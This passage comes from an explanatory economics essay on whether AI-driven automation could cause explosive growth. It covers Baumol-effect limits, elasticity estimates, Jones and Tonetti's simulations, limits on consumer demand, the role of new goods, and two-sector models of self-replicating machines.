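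Automated output's share of spending falls because its price drops faster than people buy more of it. After ten years, one unit of human services costs as much as 330 units of automated output, up from one unit at the start. Multiplication has already become so cheap that hardly anyone needs to budget for it. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* puts the cost of electricity for a minute of smartphone use at about one five-thousandth of the median wage for that minute.

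Measured growth in the example depends heavily on the prices used to add up output. At first-year prices, output would be nearly 11 times as large after ten years. American statisticians update their price weights every year, and by that method it would be about 2.1 times as large.

Coey (2025) argues that slow total growth caused by the Baumol effect is compatible with large gains in living standards, and that it is more useful to ask how much AI raises productivity in each sector. Having twenty times as much of everything that machines make would change people's lives. But if σ = 0.5 describes what people want, it would make them only about twice as well off, because the formula for Y already accounts for how much they value the extra goods.

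### Why the elasticity matters so much

When σ is 1, the fall in price offsets the rise in quantity, so the shares of spending stay constant. When σ is above 1, people spend a growing share of their income on automated output, and total growth rises towards 30%. The table repeats the example with other values of σ. Its last column shows how far output can rise relative to human services.

| σ | Growth after 5 years | Growth after 10 years | Limit |
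|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 6.5% | 2.5% | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 12.1% | 9.0% | 8 times |
| 0.9 | 14.3% | 13.2% | 512 times |
| 1 | 15.5% | 15.5% | none |
| 2 | 20.5% | 24.5% | none |

For σ below 1, the limit is

(1 / (1 − a))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where a is now the share of spending on automated output at the start. Jones and Tonetti use this formula to ask what would happen if machines became infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changed. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so with σ = 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Labour that people could do remotely on a computer earns perhaps a third of GDP. With σ = 0.3, making all of this work free and unlimited would raise GDP by just under a fifth.

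Jones later published a similar calculation in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. It gives a gain of 19% from automating half of all inputs to production, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). The formula produces that figure if the elasticity σ is 0.2, so the larger automated share and the lower elasticity happen to cancel out.

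These estimates are low partly because they hold the output of every other task fixed, whereas people who lost their jobs to AI would look for other work. If all displaced cognitive workers moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain from automating cognitive labour would be about 48% instead of 19%. More capital would raise the gain further. The calculations also leave out any speedup in research, which free cognitive work would presumably bring.

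### What machines cannot do and what people want from people

A service can remain unautomated either because machines cannot yet perform it or because customers want a person to perform it even when a machine could.

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may still do for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Rewiring is a technical problem, so once a robot can do it safely and cheaply, few customers will still want an electrician. If all human work were like rewiring, the Baumol effect would last only until automation was complete. The economy would then follow the AK model, and growth would again depend on saving and on how productive machines were.

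A machine that ran faster than any athlete would not replace professional athletes, because spectators want to see what people can do. Worship is probably similar, since a congregation may want a priest who shares its faith. Care is only partly like this, because a patient might gladly let a robot do the lifting but still want a person for company.

People still do some jobs that machines could in theory have taken over long ago, because customers prefer a human. The economist Adam Ozimek discusses such jobs in an interview with the Economic Innovation Group (2026). Live music has survived more than a century of recordings. Such preferences may remain even after every technical barrier to automation is gone, because better performance does not make a machine human.

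Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that a dislike of AI-made goods would prevent explosive growth. They think people who raise this objection may underestimate what AI could do if it could flexibly substitute for people across a wide range of tasks. This is a good reply when customers distrust machines because today's are clumsy, but it is weaker when the human is part of what they are buying.

Price may be the better reason for doubt. People who now choose a human teacher over software do so at today's prices. In the example with σ = 0.5, the price of human services relative to automated output rises 330-fold in ten years, and customers still spend 95% of their money on human services. Some would surely choose the automated service instead, though perhaps customers would still spend that much on human services, since they would be rich and would have little else to compete for.

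If people did keep paying for services that are not automated, most income would go to the workers who provide them. This would reverse the shift from wages to profits described earlier and make workers' saving habits important again. Heavy spending on human services would not by itself stop investors from building more machines, so the number of machines could in principle grow faster than total output.

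### Nearly complete automation with limited growth

So far the division between human and automated work has been fixed. In Aghion and colleagues' model, machines gradually take over more tasks. Output combines many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution between them, σ, below 1, and each task uses either capital or labour. Neither people nor machines get better at a given task, so growth comes from automating more tasks and investing in machines.

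Let h be the share of tasks that people still do. If machines were unlimited, the highest output that L workers could support would be proportional to

L / h^(1/(1 − σ))

With σ = 0.5, this upper limit on output is L/h². When people do only a tenth of the tasks, each of those tasks gets ten times as many workers as when people did every task. The output of the other tasks is no longer scarce, which raises the limit by another factor of ten. Total output can therefore be up to 100 times as high.

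Now suppose that machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks every year. The limit then rises at the rate

x / (1 − σ)

With x = 2% and σ = 0.5, growth stays at 4% a year, even though people do only about 14% of their original tasks after 100 years and less than 2% after 200. Automation can therefore be nearly complete without a growth explosion. The Baumol effect reduces spending on tasks that machines already do, while newly automated tasks add to total spending on automated tasks. In the long run these two effects can balance, keeping the shares of income going to capital and labour constant even as people do fewer tasks.

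This result assumes that people save enough to build the machines. If they do not, capital becomes the scarce input instead of labour. With a constant population and a constant A, long-run growth is the lower of two rates:

sA − δ and x / (1 − σ)

With a saving rate of 40%, the example economy (A = 0.5, δ = 0.1) saves enough to grow by 10% a year. If σ = 0.5, it reaches that rate only if machines take over at least 5% of the remaining human tasks each year. When automation is slower than this, saving more raises the level of output somewhat but not its long-run growth rate. The saving rate limits growth only when automation is faster. Growth of 30% would require both a saving rate of 80% and the automation of 15% of the remaining tasks each year, a pace that halves the share of tasks done by humans about every four and a half years.

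The same arithmetic applies within AI research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the share of research tasks that AI can do puts a ceiling on research capacity, however much computing power is available. With σ = 0.5, AI that does 90% of the tasks allows at most a hundredfold increase over human researchers alone, and AI that does 99% allows a 10,000-fold increase.

The constant pace of automation in this argument is an unexplained assumption. In *Data-Driven Automation*, the pace depends on data from production. When tasks are complements, firms direct capital to the tasks that limit output, which generates data that makes machines better at those tasks. Machines therefore improve about as fast at tasks on the edge of automation as at other tasks. The spread of automation then outweighs the Baumol effect, so capital's share of income rises.

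### Estimates from past automation

History gives some reason to expect a slow effect. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, despite electricity, the internal combustion engine, semiconductors and the internet. Conversable Economist notes that these inventions may have been necessary just to keep growth at 2%. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. People still have to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

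Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much past automation contributed to growth. In their model, either a machine or a worker can perform each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Unlike in Aghion and colleagues' model, machines and people can both improve at each task, and at different speeds. Productivity growth (the growth in output that extra capital and labour do not explain) is then

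baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline includes people's own improvement and anything else that raises productivity on every task. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti estimate that the baseline was at most −0.1% a year and that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying that gap by capital's 35% share of income and adding the baseline gives the observed productivity growth of about 1.2% a year.

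The share of tasks that machines perform rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had not moved into new tasks and this share had stayed at its 1950 level, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Machines would have improved just as quickly, but the tasks they performed would have taken up less and less of total spending, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero.

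The task measurements are the least certain part of the work. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in different decades. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on the machines' advantage drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. In an early version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT "the key 'weak link'" in their results.

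#### Simulating the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add the loop between output and research. New ideas improve machines, which leads firms to automate more tasks. They assume that investment in capital is always 20% of output, σ is 0.3, and people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year.

Whether this loop leads to an explosion depends on a single number, roughly

Φ = (0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3%

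The automation rate is the share of remaining human tasks that machines initially take over each year, 1.43 is 1/(1 − σ), and 3% is initial output growth. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Like the condition for hyperbolic growth, this one does not include the saving rate.

In the first simulation, the whole economy continues to automate as private business has since 1950, at 1.7% a year. Growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. A more exact formula puts Φ at 0.95, which implies long-run growth of 19% a year once population growth of 1% is included, but the economy takes a very long time to reach that rate. Small errors in Φ change this long-run rate a great deal. It would be 9% if Φ were 0.9, and 32% if Φ were 0.97.

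The second simulation assumes that the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, at about 4% a year, which makes Φ about 2. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, on the way to a singularity around 2060. The simulation starts with growth about twice as fast as in reality, so it is better read as a high-end scenario for automation at historical speeds than as a forecast.

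Jones and Tonetti run each simulation under three assumptions about the last tasks: machines eventually do them all, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If people keep 3%, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve, even when machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers. If automation follows past patterns, however, the three paths look almost the same for the next 75 years, so whether a few services stay human forever has little effect on growth during that time.

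The numbers have changed between versions of the paper, but the overall picture has not. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the gain in income by 2060 at 19%, compared with 13% in the March version described above. Another version followed in May. In slides from that month, Jones shows growth reaching 3% later this century if past patterns continue. If all machines improve as quickly as computers, a case he calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13%. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, the revised paper puts this in 2040 and uses a σ of 0.2.

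### Whether automation could go much faster

The blog Bayesian Investor accepts the model but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects robots to be able to do general work about as well as people by around 2030. The remaining bottlenecks would then be things like energy, and the elasticity between human and automated tasks would no longer matter. The blog also notes that the data behind Jones and Tonetti's estimates end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that learn many tasks at once.

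If σ = 0.3, growth of 30% requires machines to take over 21% of the remaining human tasks each year, about five times the rate in the computer industry. No rate in Jones and Tonetti's data is close to that. But their data mostly describe machines that engineers designed for one task at a time, and general-purpose robots could take over many tasks at once.

Bayesian Investor's main evidence is the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, along with similar trends on other tests. This is good evidence about cognitive work. The blog extends it to physical work, arguing that robots now learn well enough and that the remaining work is mostly ordinary hardware engineering. That may be right, but it is much less certain. Jones cites self-driving cars as a warning, because the shift to them is still gradual more than 20 years after the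 American defence agency DARPA's 2005 contest for driverless vehicles. Jones also notes that radiologists, who do more than read scans, are more numerous and better paid today than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also questions the model's structure. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, so research can't target a particular bottleneck. Real companies have strong reasons to target bottlenecks. After ten years in the example with σ = 0.5, 95% of spending goes to human services, so a machine that could perform them would have nearly the whole economy as its market. The Baumol effect therefore increases the reward for automating the remaining services, at least where the obstacle is technical.

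Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers that people can add through investment, and separating ideas about AI from other ideas so that AI can improve itself. The simulations take research productivity from historical data, but AI might change it. These changes would probably all speed up growth, but Coey has not built a model that includes them and concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model".

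### How much growth fits under the limit

A boom is possible even under a permanent limit. One of Erdil and Besiroglu's arguments for explosive growth is that rapid automation could cause a large, though possibly temporary, surge in output. They also complain that many arguments about bottlenecks include no estimate of how much growth the bottleneck would allow. The formula for nearly complete automation gives a rough estimate for the Baumol effect.

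By Jones and Tonetti's numbers, people still do 19% of tasks and earn 58% of income. Suppose machines take over all but 5% of tasks, and capital becomes so plentiful that only human work limits output. With σ = 0.3, output would then be about 8.5 times as high as today, even if people never became more productive at their tasks. If machines took over all but 1% of tasks, output would be about 85 times as high as today.

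The growth rate depends on how long this takes. An 8.5-fold rise over 40 years is growth of 5.5% a year. Over eight years it is 31% a year, which is an explosion by the usual definition, even though it must end. An 85-fold rise would allow about 17 years of 30% growth. People must also save enough to build the machines. At the example economy's productivity, 31% growth requires them to reinvest 82% of output.

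The calculation also assumes that everyone works in the remaining human jobs. An accountant can probably learn to provide companionship, but most accountants could not become professional athletes. If displaced workers could not do the remaining jobs, or if customers wanted only a few famous performers, the limit would be considerably lower.

### Why σ is hard to estimate

Jones and Tonetti base their σ of 0.3 mainly on estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour. The average estimate in one survey is 0.3, and recent studies find values between 0.4 and 0.7. These estimates include the effect of firms moving tasks from workers to machines when prices change, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower.

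Computers provide similar evidence. Their share of income in American private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though computing power became vastly cheaper and more plentiful. Computers also took over new tasks in that time, which by itself should have raised their share. We would expect this fall if more computing is a poor substitute for everything else production needs.

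However, neither kind of evidence is much help in predicting whether people would accept a machine in place of a nurse or a priest. That depends on consumers' tastes rather than on how firms combine inputs. It also depends on how consumers respond when relative prices change by a factor of hundreds. The estimates come from much smaller price changes, and σ may be different for larger ones.

Jones and Tonetti use a fixed list of tasks and treat inventions as new ways of doing existing tasks, so a tractor is a new way to till the soil. They also tried a version in which people invent new kinds of goods, and report that many of its predictions were similar. But an AI product not yet imagined could be a closer substitute for human company than anything now for sale, and we cannot estimate how close from past spending data.

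People and machines may also work together on the remaining tasks. Coey notes that better machines would then make workers more productive at the bottleneck. In Jones and Tonetti's model, by contrast, workers improve at their own tasks by only 0.5% a year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection to be consistent with the low baseline in their historical estimates. In the two-part example, if help from machines let human services grow by 5% a year instead of 1%, long-run growth would also be 5%.

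Moderate errors in σ are enough to change the conclusion. When half of spending starts out on automated output and σ is 0.5, total output can at most double relative to human services. Growth of 30% a year would reach that limit in less than three years. If σ is 0.9, human services are still essential, but output can rise 512-fold, which would take more than two decades at the same growth rate.

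## Whether consumers run out of things to want

Even if machines could supply every good and service, growth in consumption would slow if people stopped wanting more. Arguments for such a limit often conflate three claims. The first is that people want only so much of any single good, such as bread. The second extends this to all the goods that exist today, and the third, the most far-reaching, to anything anyone could ever invent.

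People who have enough bread can spend their money on something else, so a limit on how much people want of any single good does not limit total consumption. If people wanted no more of any existing good, consumption would stop growing until somebody invented new ones. Consumption would be bounded permanently only if the limit also covered everything that could be invented. There is strong evidence for limits on single goods, but much less for a limit on existing goods as a whole, and nobody can directly test how people would respond to goods that do not exist yet.

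### Artificial light

Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, uses light to argue that AI may add less to growth than people expect. New Savanna's *AI and economic growth* (2025) quotes him as writing that we do not use 40,000 times more light than in 1800: "Maybe 100x. Human demand has limits." Imas repeats the example in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* and puts the fall in the real price of light at 40,000-fold.

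The historical record shows a much larger rise in use. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) reconstructs the price and use of lighting in Britain from records of candles, gas, kerosene and electricity, using the economist William Nordhaus's estimates of how much light each source gives. Multiplying the paper's prices by use per person and dividing by average income gives the share of income spent on lighting, shown in the last column below.

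| Year | Price per million lumen-hours (2000 pounds) | Use per person (thousand lumen-hours) | Spending as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 8,000 | 1.1 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | 2,600 | 13 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | 250 | 255 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | 18 | 3,100 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | 2.5 | 13,000 | 0.2% |

In 1800 the average person used about as much light each day as one candle gives in 15 minutes. By 2000 average use, including the lights in streets, shops and offices, was equal to two 60-watt bulbs burning day and night. The price of light fell about 3,000-fold and use per person rose about 13,000-fold. Because the population also grew, total use rose 40,000-fold, an increase that Garicano says did not happen.

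Fouquet's *The Long Run Demand for Lighting (1711-2008)* gives somewhat different figures, with a 4,000-fold fall in price and a 16,000-fold rise in use per person. The 40,000-fold fall in price probably goes back to Nordhaus, who in 1996 also measured the price of light in hours of work. British incomes rose nearly tenfold over the two centuries, so Fouquet and Pearson's figures imply that the price of light fell about 30,000-fold relative to income.

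Garicano's conclusion still fits the twentieth century. After 1900 the price of light fell 100-fold but use rose only about 50-fold, so its share of spending shrank even though incomes were rising. Fouquet and Pearson estimate that in the 1890s a 10% rise in income raised light use by about 35%, because better lamps let people work, study and socialise after dark. By 2000 the same rise added only about 3%. They warn that these estimates may partly reflect their statistical method, but the prices and quantities show the same change of direction.

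Demand for a good can therefore grow faster than its price falls for a century before it begins to lag behind. Many AI products may still be at the early stage, so their rapid growth today does not show that people will always want more of them. Food passed that stage long ago. Harford (2025) notes in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that another doubling of farm productivity would barely register in GDP. But people spent the money they no longer needed for food and light on other things, and total consumption kept growing.

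### The goods that exist today

John Maynard Keynes made the best-known case for a broader limit in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that living standards in the leading countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century, and that people might then need to work only 15 hours a week. He divided needs into absolute ones, which we feel whatever other people have, and relative ones, which we feel only because meeting them puts us above others. He thought absolute needs could soon be met, and that people would then turn to "non-economic purposes".

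The forecast for income has held up well. Average British income more than tripled between 1950 and 2000 alone, by Fouquet and Pearson's figures. But the 15-hour week has not arrived. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* attributes this to the well-off taking most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. That might explain why people on ordinary wages still work long hours, but it does not show that they would stop buying more if they were richer.

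Keynes expected satisfied people to work less, but if machines do the work, more leisure need not reduce output.

Relative needs may never be satisfied, as Keynes acknowledged, because only one family can own the largest house in town. Their effect on growth depends on what people compete for. Competition for larger yachts leads shipyards to produce more, while competition for a few plots beside a natural beach raises their price without raising output. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, lists beaches, historical artefacts and clear flight paths for private jets among the goods that could hold growth back. He gives about a one-in-three chance that these or something else in fixed supply, such as a natural resource or human contact, will permanently limit GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold.

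#### How spending changes with income

As people get richer, they change what they buy even if prices stay the same. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) estimates these income effects from American household budgets. When an average household's total spending rises by 1%, it spends 0.37% more on farm products, 0.83% more on manufactured goods and 1.20% more on services. If the household doubled its total spending at unchanged prices, it would spend about 30% more on farm products, 80% more on manufactured goods and 130% more on services.

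The same paper uses employment data from 39 countries since the Second World War to separate income effects from price effects. Income effects account for 98% of the shift between farming and manufacturing that the model predicts within countries, and for at least 73% of the shift between manufacturing and services. The model predicts services less well than farming. The economist Timo Boppart had earlier found that income and price effects contribute about equally. Comin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Boppart's model, which ties the two effects together.

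If income effects are this strong, people would keep moving their spending towards services even if services became as cheap as manufactured goods. This shift adds to the price-driven one described in the previous section, and slows growth for as long as services are hard to automate. If machines could provide the services that richer people want, the same income effects would move spending towards the automated part of the economy.

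The tendency to move towards services shows no sign of fading. Comin and colleagues find similar patterns among American households above and below the median income, and among households in India. But such estimates cannot show whether people are running out of things to want, because they take total spending as given and measure only how people divide it.

#### What the very rich do with their money

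The spending of the very rich is a more direct test, but good evidence is scarce. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, suggest that an extra dollar may be worth almost nothing to Bill Gates or Jeff Bezos, but they offer this as an illustration and do not measure it. Imas's model assumes, for the sake of example, that workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. Even a measured gap between workers and owners would be hard to interpret, because people who leave most of their income unspent may want nothing more or may be saving for status or power.

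There is clearer evidence that richer people buy a wider range of things. Michelacci, Paciello and Pozzi, in *The Extensive Margin of Aggregate Consumption Demand*, find that about half of the changes in total American spending on non-durable goods come from changes in which products households buy. When incomes rise, most of the products households add were already on sale. Someone who has enough of their usual goods may therefore still want many other products already on the market.

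A person who spends $10 million a year consumes more than a hundred times as much as the average American. If everyone wanted to live like that, demand for existing kinds of goods could, by a rough calculation, keep up with 30% annual growth for more than 17 years. The true figure could be much lower, since part of the $10 million pays for servants and exclusive locations that not everyone can have at once.

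### Goods that do not exist yet

The banker Nathan Rothschild was enormously rich, but he died of an infection in 1836, before antibiotics existed. Trammell and Jones use this example to argue that even unlimited amounts of existing goods may bring only limited well-being, and that new goods can raise the limit.

Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, sets out the argument with an imaginary society whose only consumption good is horses. Each additional horse adds less to well-being, and no number of horses would make life as good as an ordinary life in a rich country today. In a simple version of his model, all goods cost the same and people spread their consumption C evenly over L different goods. Well-being is then

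L × u(C/L)

where u is the well-being that each good provides. The value of extra consumption depends on C/L, the amount of each good that a person already has. If consumption and the number of goods both double, an extra unit is worth as much as before.

New goods also give people a reason to save. The rule for consumption growth from earlier becomes

growth rate of consumption = growth rate of L + (r − ρ) / η

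where r is the return on saving. With η = 4, for example, widening the range of goods by 5% a year raises the example economy's growth from 9.5% to 14.5% and its saving rate from 39% to 49%. In an abstract that Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023) reproduces, Trammell concludes that growth models usually exaggerate how far richer people will turn away from consumption.

A new product has this effect only if it does something that larger amounts of older goods cannot. A loaf twice the usual size does not qualify, because it offers nothing that two ordinary loaves do not. Imas gives air conditioning, international travel, cosmetic surgery and video games as past examples, and suggests that AI companions or life-extending treatments could be future ones.

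#### How fast people would have to invent them

The number of new goods a growth explosion requires depends on how quickly people tire of existing ones. With a constant η, consumption can grow without any new goods, though more slowly. At the other extreme, if people want only a fixed amount of each good, consumption can grow only as fast as the number of goods. Growth of 30% a year would then require 14 times as many goods after ten years and 190 times as many after twenty.

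Past progress was probably much slower. Trammell suggests estimating it from the observation that people dislike risk more than their saving implies. For example, suppose savings earn 5%, impatience is 1% and consumption grows by 2% a year. The usual rule then implies an η of 2. If people's attitude to risk instead implies an η of 4, growth of 1% a year in the range of goods could reconcile the two. The true rate could be lower, because habits and rivalry with neighbours would also lead people to save more than their attitude to risk suggests.

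Automated research could speed up invention, and companies would have good reason to direct it towards people with money to spend, especially if those people already had enough of everything on sale. *Unequal gains from product innovations* (2017) finds that American companies introduced more new products for high-income households as demand from these households grew. The resulting competition also lowered the prices of existing products, so annual inflation was 0.65 percentage points lower for households earning above $100,000 than for those earning less than $30,000.

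#### Only 24 hours in a day

People also need time to enjoy what they buy. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night has about 5,800 waking hours a year, or nearly six hours for each of 1,000 goods. If the number of goods rose 190-fold, each would get less than two minutes.

But goods differ in how much time they need. A film takes two hours of attention, while a warm house, clean water or a vaccine takes almost none. People can also use several things at once or spend more on each hour. American output in 2024 was about $15 per person for each waking hour. After 20 years of 30% annual growth, it would be about $2,800 at constant prices. Some people already spend that much on an hour in a private jet, so limited time alone need not stop consumption from growing this far. After 40 years, the figure would be over half a million dollars an hour, and it is hard to imagine what ordinary people would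 buy.

Automation would also free some time. A person who gave up a job that took 2,000 hours a year would have about 50% more waking hours for other things, but this could happen only once. Longer lives would give people more years in which to consume without raising the most they could enjoy in any one year. A growing population would add hours every year, though probably at a rate far below 30%.

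### How statistics record new goods

National accounts may miss much of the benefit of new goods. Statisticians measure real growth by comparing prices and quantities from one year to the next, but a product that appears this year had no price last year. The economist John Hicks proposed replacing the missing price with the price at which nobody would have bought the product.

Diewert and Feenstra's *Estimating the Benefits of New Products* compares ways to estimate that price. The estimated benefit depends heavily on the method. Suppose a household buys ten units of a new product at $20 each, and a price 1% higher would make it buy 2% less. If its demand curve is a straight line, the household would buy none at $30, and the product's arrival is worth $50 to it. If a 1% price increase always makes it buy 2% less, no price is high enough to end its demand, and the benefit is $200. Statistics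 that ignore the product's arrival don't count any of this benefit.

Measured growth also leaves out free products, because it weights each product by its share of spending. Garicano tells Epoch AI that if AI made medical and legal services free, consumers would gain enormously, but those services would disappear from GDP. Some researchers try to measure the missing value by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a free service for a time.

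Nordhaus proposed valuing a new good by the extra income that would make up for its absence. Trammell objects that sometimes no amount of income would be enough, as Rothschild's case suggests. If so, better price estimates may still not put real consumption in 1836 and today on a common scale.

New goods can reduce measured growth while making people better off. In one of Trammell's examples, people consume only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1% a year. Through the Baumol effect, measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%. People have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and they have music as well.

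In another of Trammell's models, goods become free and unlimited one after another at a steady pace. By the time a good becomes free, people have shifted all their spending to goods that are still scarce. Well-being rises by the same amount in each period, but GDP grows exponentially, at a continuous rate of 400% per period. If a period lasts 200 years, GDP grows 2% a year. If AI compressed the same sequence of inventions into 15 years, measured growth would be about 30% a year.

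Measured GDP can grow exponentially even if the number of goods does not, because GDP statistics include the rapid growth of each good while people still spend money on it. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii 2024) derives conditions under which a constant number of new goods per year can sustain steady growth in measured GDP. Under those conditions, invention would have to speed up for measured growth to explode, but the number of goods would not have to keep doubling.

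Trammell and Jones try to measure well-being without calculating real consumption. They start from the amount people will pay to avoid a small risk of death, which reflects how much those people value the rest of their lives compared with an extra dollar. They then use interest rates to infer how quickly the value of an extra dollar changes. Their preliminary estimates suggest that Americans' lifetime well-being has risen five- to sevenfold since 1940, compared with about twofold under a standard method that ignores new goods.

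New goods may explain the difference, but the estimates are fragile. If the interest rate were one percentage point higher throughout, the sevenfold rise would shrink to about threefold. In the calculation behind the sevenfold figure, well-being also falls by 0.5% a year since 1980, even though the internet and the smartphone arrived in that period.

Trammell still thinks full automation would probably make GDP grow far faster than it does now, but that it could also make GDP grow more slowly than today if new goods draw spending towards things whose output rises slowly. Allowing for this, slow adoption and goods in fixed supply, he estimates about a 50% chance that GDP growth never exceeds ten times its present rate.

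## Whether machines could keep multiplying while consumption stalls

The number of machines might keep growing even if consumption slows, whether because people want human services or because they have enough. Most of the models so far cannot show this, because they have only one kind of output, which people can either consume or turn into capital. In reality, people cannot consume industrial robots or turn haircuts into factory equipment. In a model where separate sectors make machines and consumer goods, the two can grow at very different rates.

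### An economy with two sectors

Rebelo (1990), in *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*, set out a model with this split. One sector uses capital alone to make more capital. The other makes consumer goods from capital and something in fixed supply, such as land. Trammell and Korinek apply the idea to AI, with self-replicating machines as the capital and human labour as the fixed input. If X is the number of machines that make consumer goods, the rest make machines:

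yearly increase in K = A(K − X) − δK

C = F(X, L)

The number of workers, L, stays constant. Consumption, C, includes services, so it can also stand for a mix of things that machines make alone and services that people provide alone. In the example economy (A = 0.5, δ = 0.1), the stock of machines would grow by 40% a year if every machine were used to make more machines.

Rebelo shows that growth needs only a "core" of capital goods whose production does not use the fixed input, here human labor, directly or indirectly. Office buildings could therefore still need human builders. But if robots need chips and chip factories need human technicians, robots do not belong to the core.

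Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, call the corresponding requirement self-replication. In their example, robots and other machinery make new robots, and each robot does the work of ν people. However much other machinery there is, one unit of robot work can produce at most 2ν units of new robot work. If ν is 0.4, the limit is 0.8 units, so the robots cannot replace themselves without human help. If ν is 0.6, the limit is 1.2 units, and robots can multiply without people. The argument also requires some households to be patient enough to invest at the return on machines, but the others need not save at all.

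### When consumption grows more slowly than machines

Suppose first that the elasticity σ between machines and people in the consumer sector is 1:

C = X^α × L^(1 − α)

With 1% more machines, the sector makes α% more consumer goods. If α is 1/3, consumption grows a third as fast as the stock of machines.

Owners can use a machine to make consumer goods or to make more machines, and in equilibrium both uses pay equally well. As machines multiply, each one adds less to consumption, so the price of a machine in consumer goods falls. This lowers the return on saving. The owner of 100 machines has 140 a year later, but each is worth less. Putting this lower return into the rule for consumption growth gives

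growth rate of capital = (A − δ − ρ) / (1 − α + αη)

With α = 1/3, impatience ρ of 2% and curvature η of 2, the number of machines in the example economy grows by 28.5% a year and consumption by 9.5%. All growth rates here compound continuously, so 28.5% means about 33% over a full year. With a single kind of output, both would grow by 19%, so the split speeds up machine growth and slows consumption growth.

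The price of a machine falls by 19% a year, so the value of the whole stock rises by 9.5%, the same rate as consumption. Investment stays at about 53% of output by value, and the labour share is also constant. Workers receive two thirds of the income from consumer goods, which is about 32% of all income once the income from making machines is included.

Falling machine prices also reduce the saving that rapid growth requires. If people save a fixed share s of their income after replacing worn-out machines, Rebelo's formula for the growth of capital is

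s(A − δ) / (α + (1 − α)s)

In the example economy, saving half of this net income makes the number of machines grow by 30% a year. If the economy produced only one kind of output, the same growth would require saving three quarters of net income. Consumption in the example economy grows by only 10% a year, so whether growth is explosive already depends on whether one measures machines or consumption.

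Trammell and Korinek compare this case to recent decades, in which manufacturing has become more capital-intensive while consumer services still employ many people. But they do not build on it, because the constant labour share requires σ to be exactly 1. Rebelo assumed this value so that both sectors could grow at steady rates.

### When consumption levels off

Trammell and Korinek note that if σ is below 1 in the consumer sector, human labour continues to limit consumption however many machines there are. The stock of machines can still grow. The following calculation extends their model and is not taken from published work.

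When consumption levels off, the rule for consumption growth says that the return on saving must equal impatience, or 2% in the example economy. A stock of machines can still grow by 40% a year if its owner reinvests everything. For the return in consumer goods to be only 2%, the price of a machine must fall by 38% a year. Once machines are plentiful, a 1% increase in their number lowers their price by 1/σ%. The number of machines must therefore grow at the rate

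σ(A − δ − ρ)

With σ = 0.5, the stock grows by 19% a year. The price falls by 38% a year, so the stock's total value falls by 19%. The curvature η drops out of the formula because it measures how fast extra consumption loses its value, and here consumption hardly changes.

In this example, C = 2 / (1/X + 1/L), X and L both start at 1, and η = 2. Households then choose to use 58% of machines to make other machines, and the number of machines grows by 19% a year from the start. The table gives quantities, prices and values relative to their starting levels. Measured growth uses regularly updated prices.

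| Year | Machines | Consumption | Price of a machine | Value of all machines | Investment's share of output | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 41% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 6.7 | 1.74 | 0.068 | 0.45 | 15% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 45 | 1.96 | 0.0019 | 0.09 | 3% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 299 | 1.99 | 0.00004 | 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.2% |

After 30 years there are about 300 times as many machines, but consumption has not quite doubled and never will. Measured growth falls towards consumption growth, which is zero in this example. If people became 1% more productive each year, measured growth and consumption growth would both settle at 1%.

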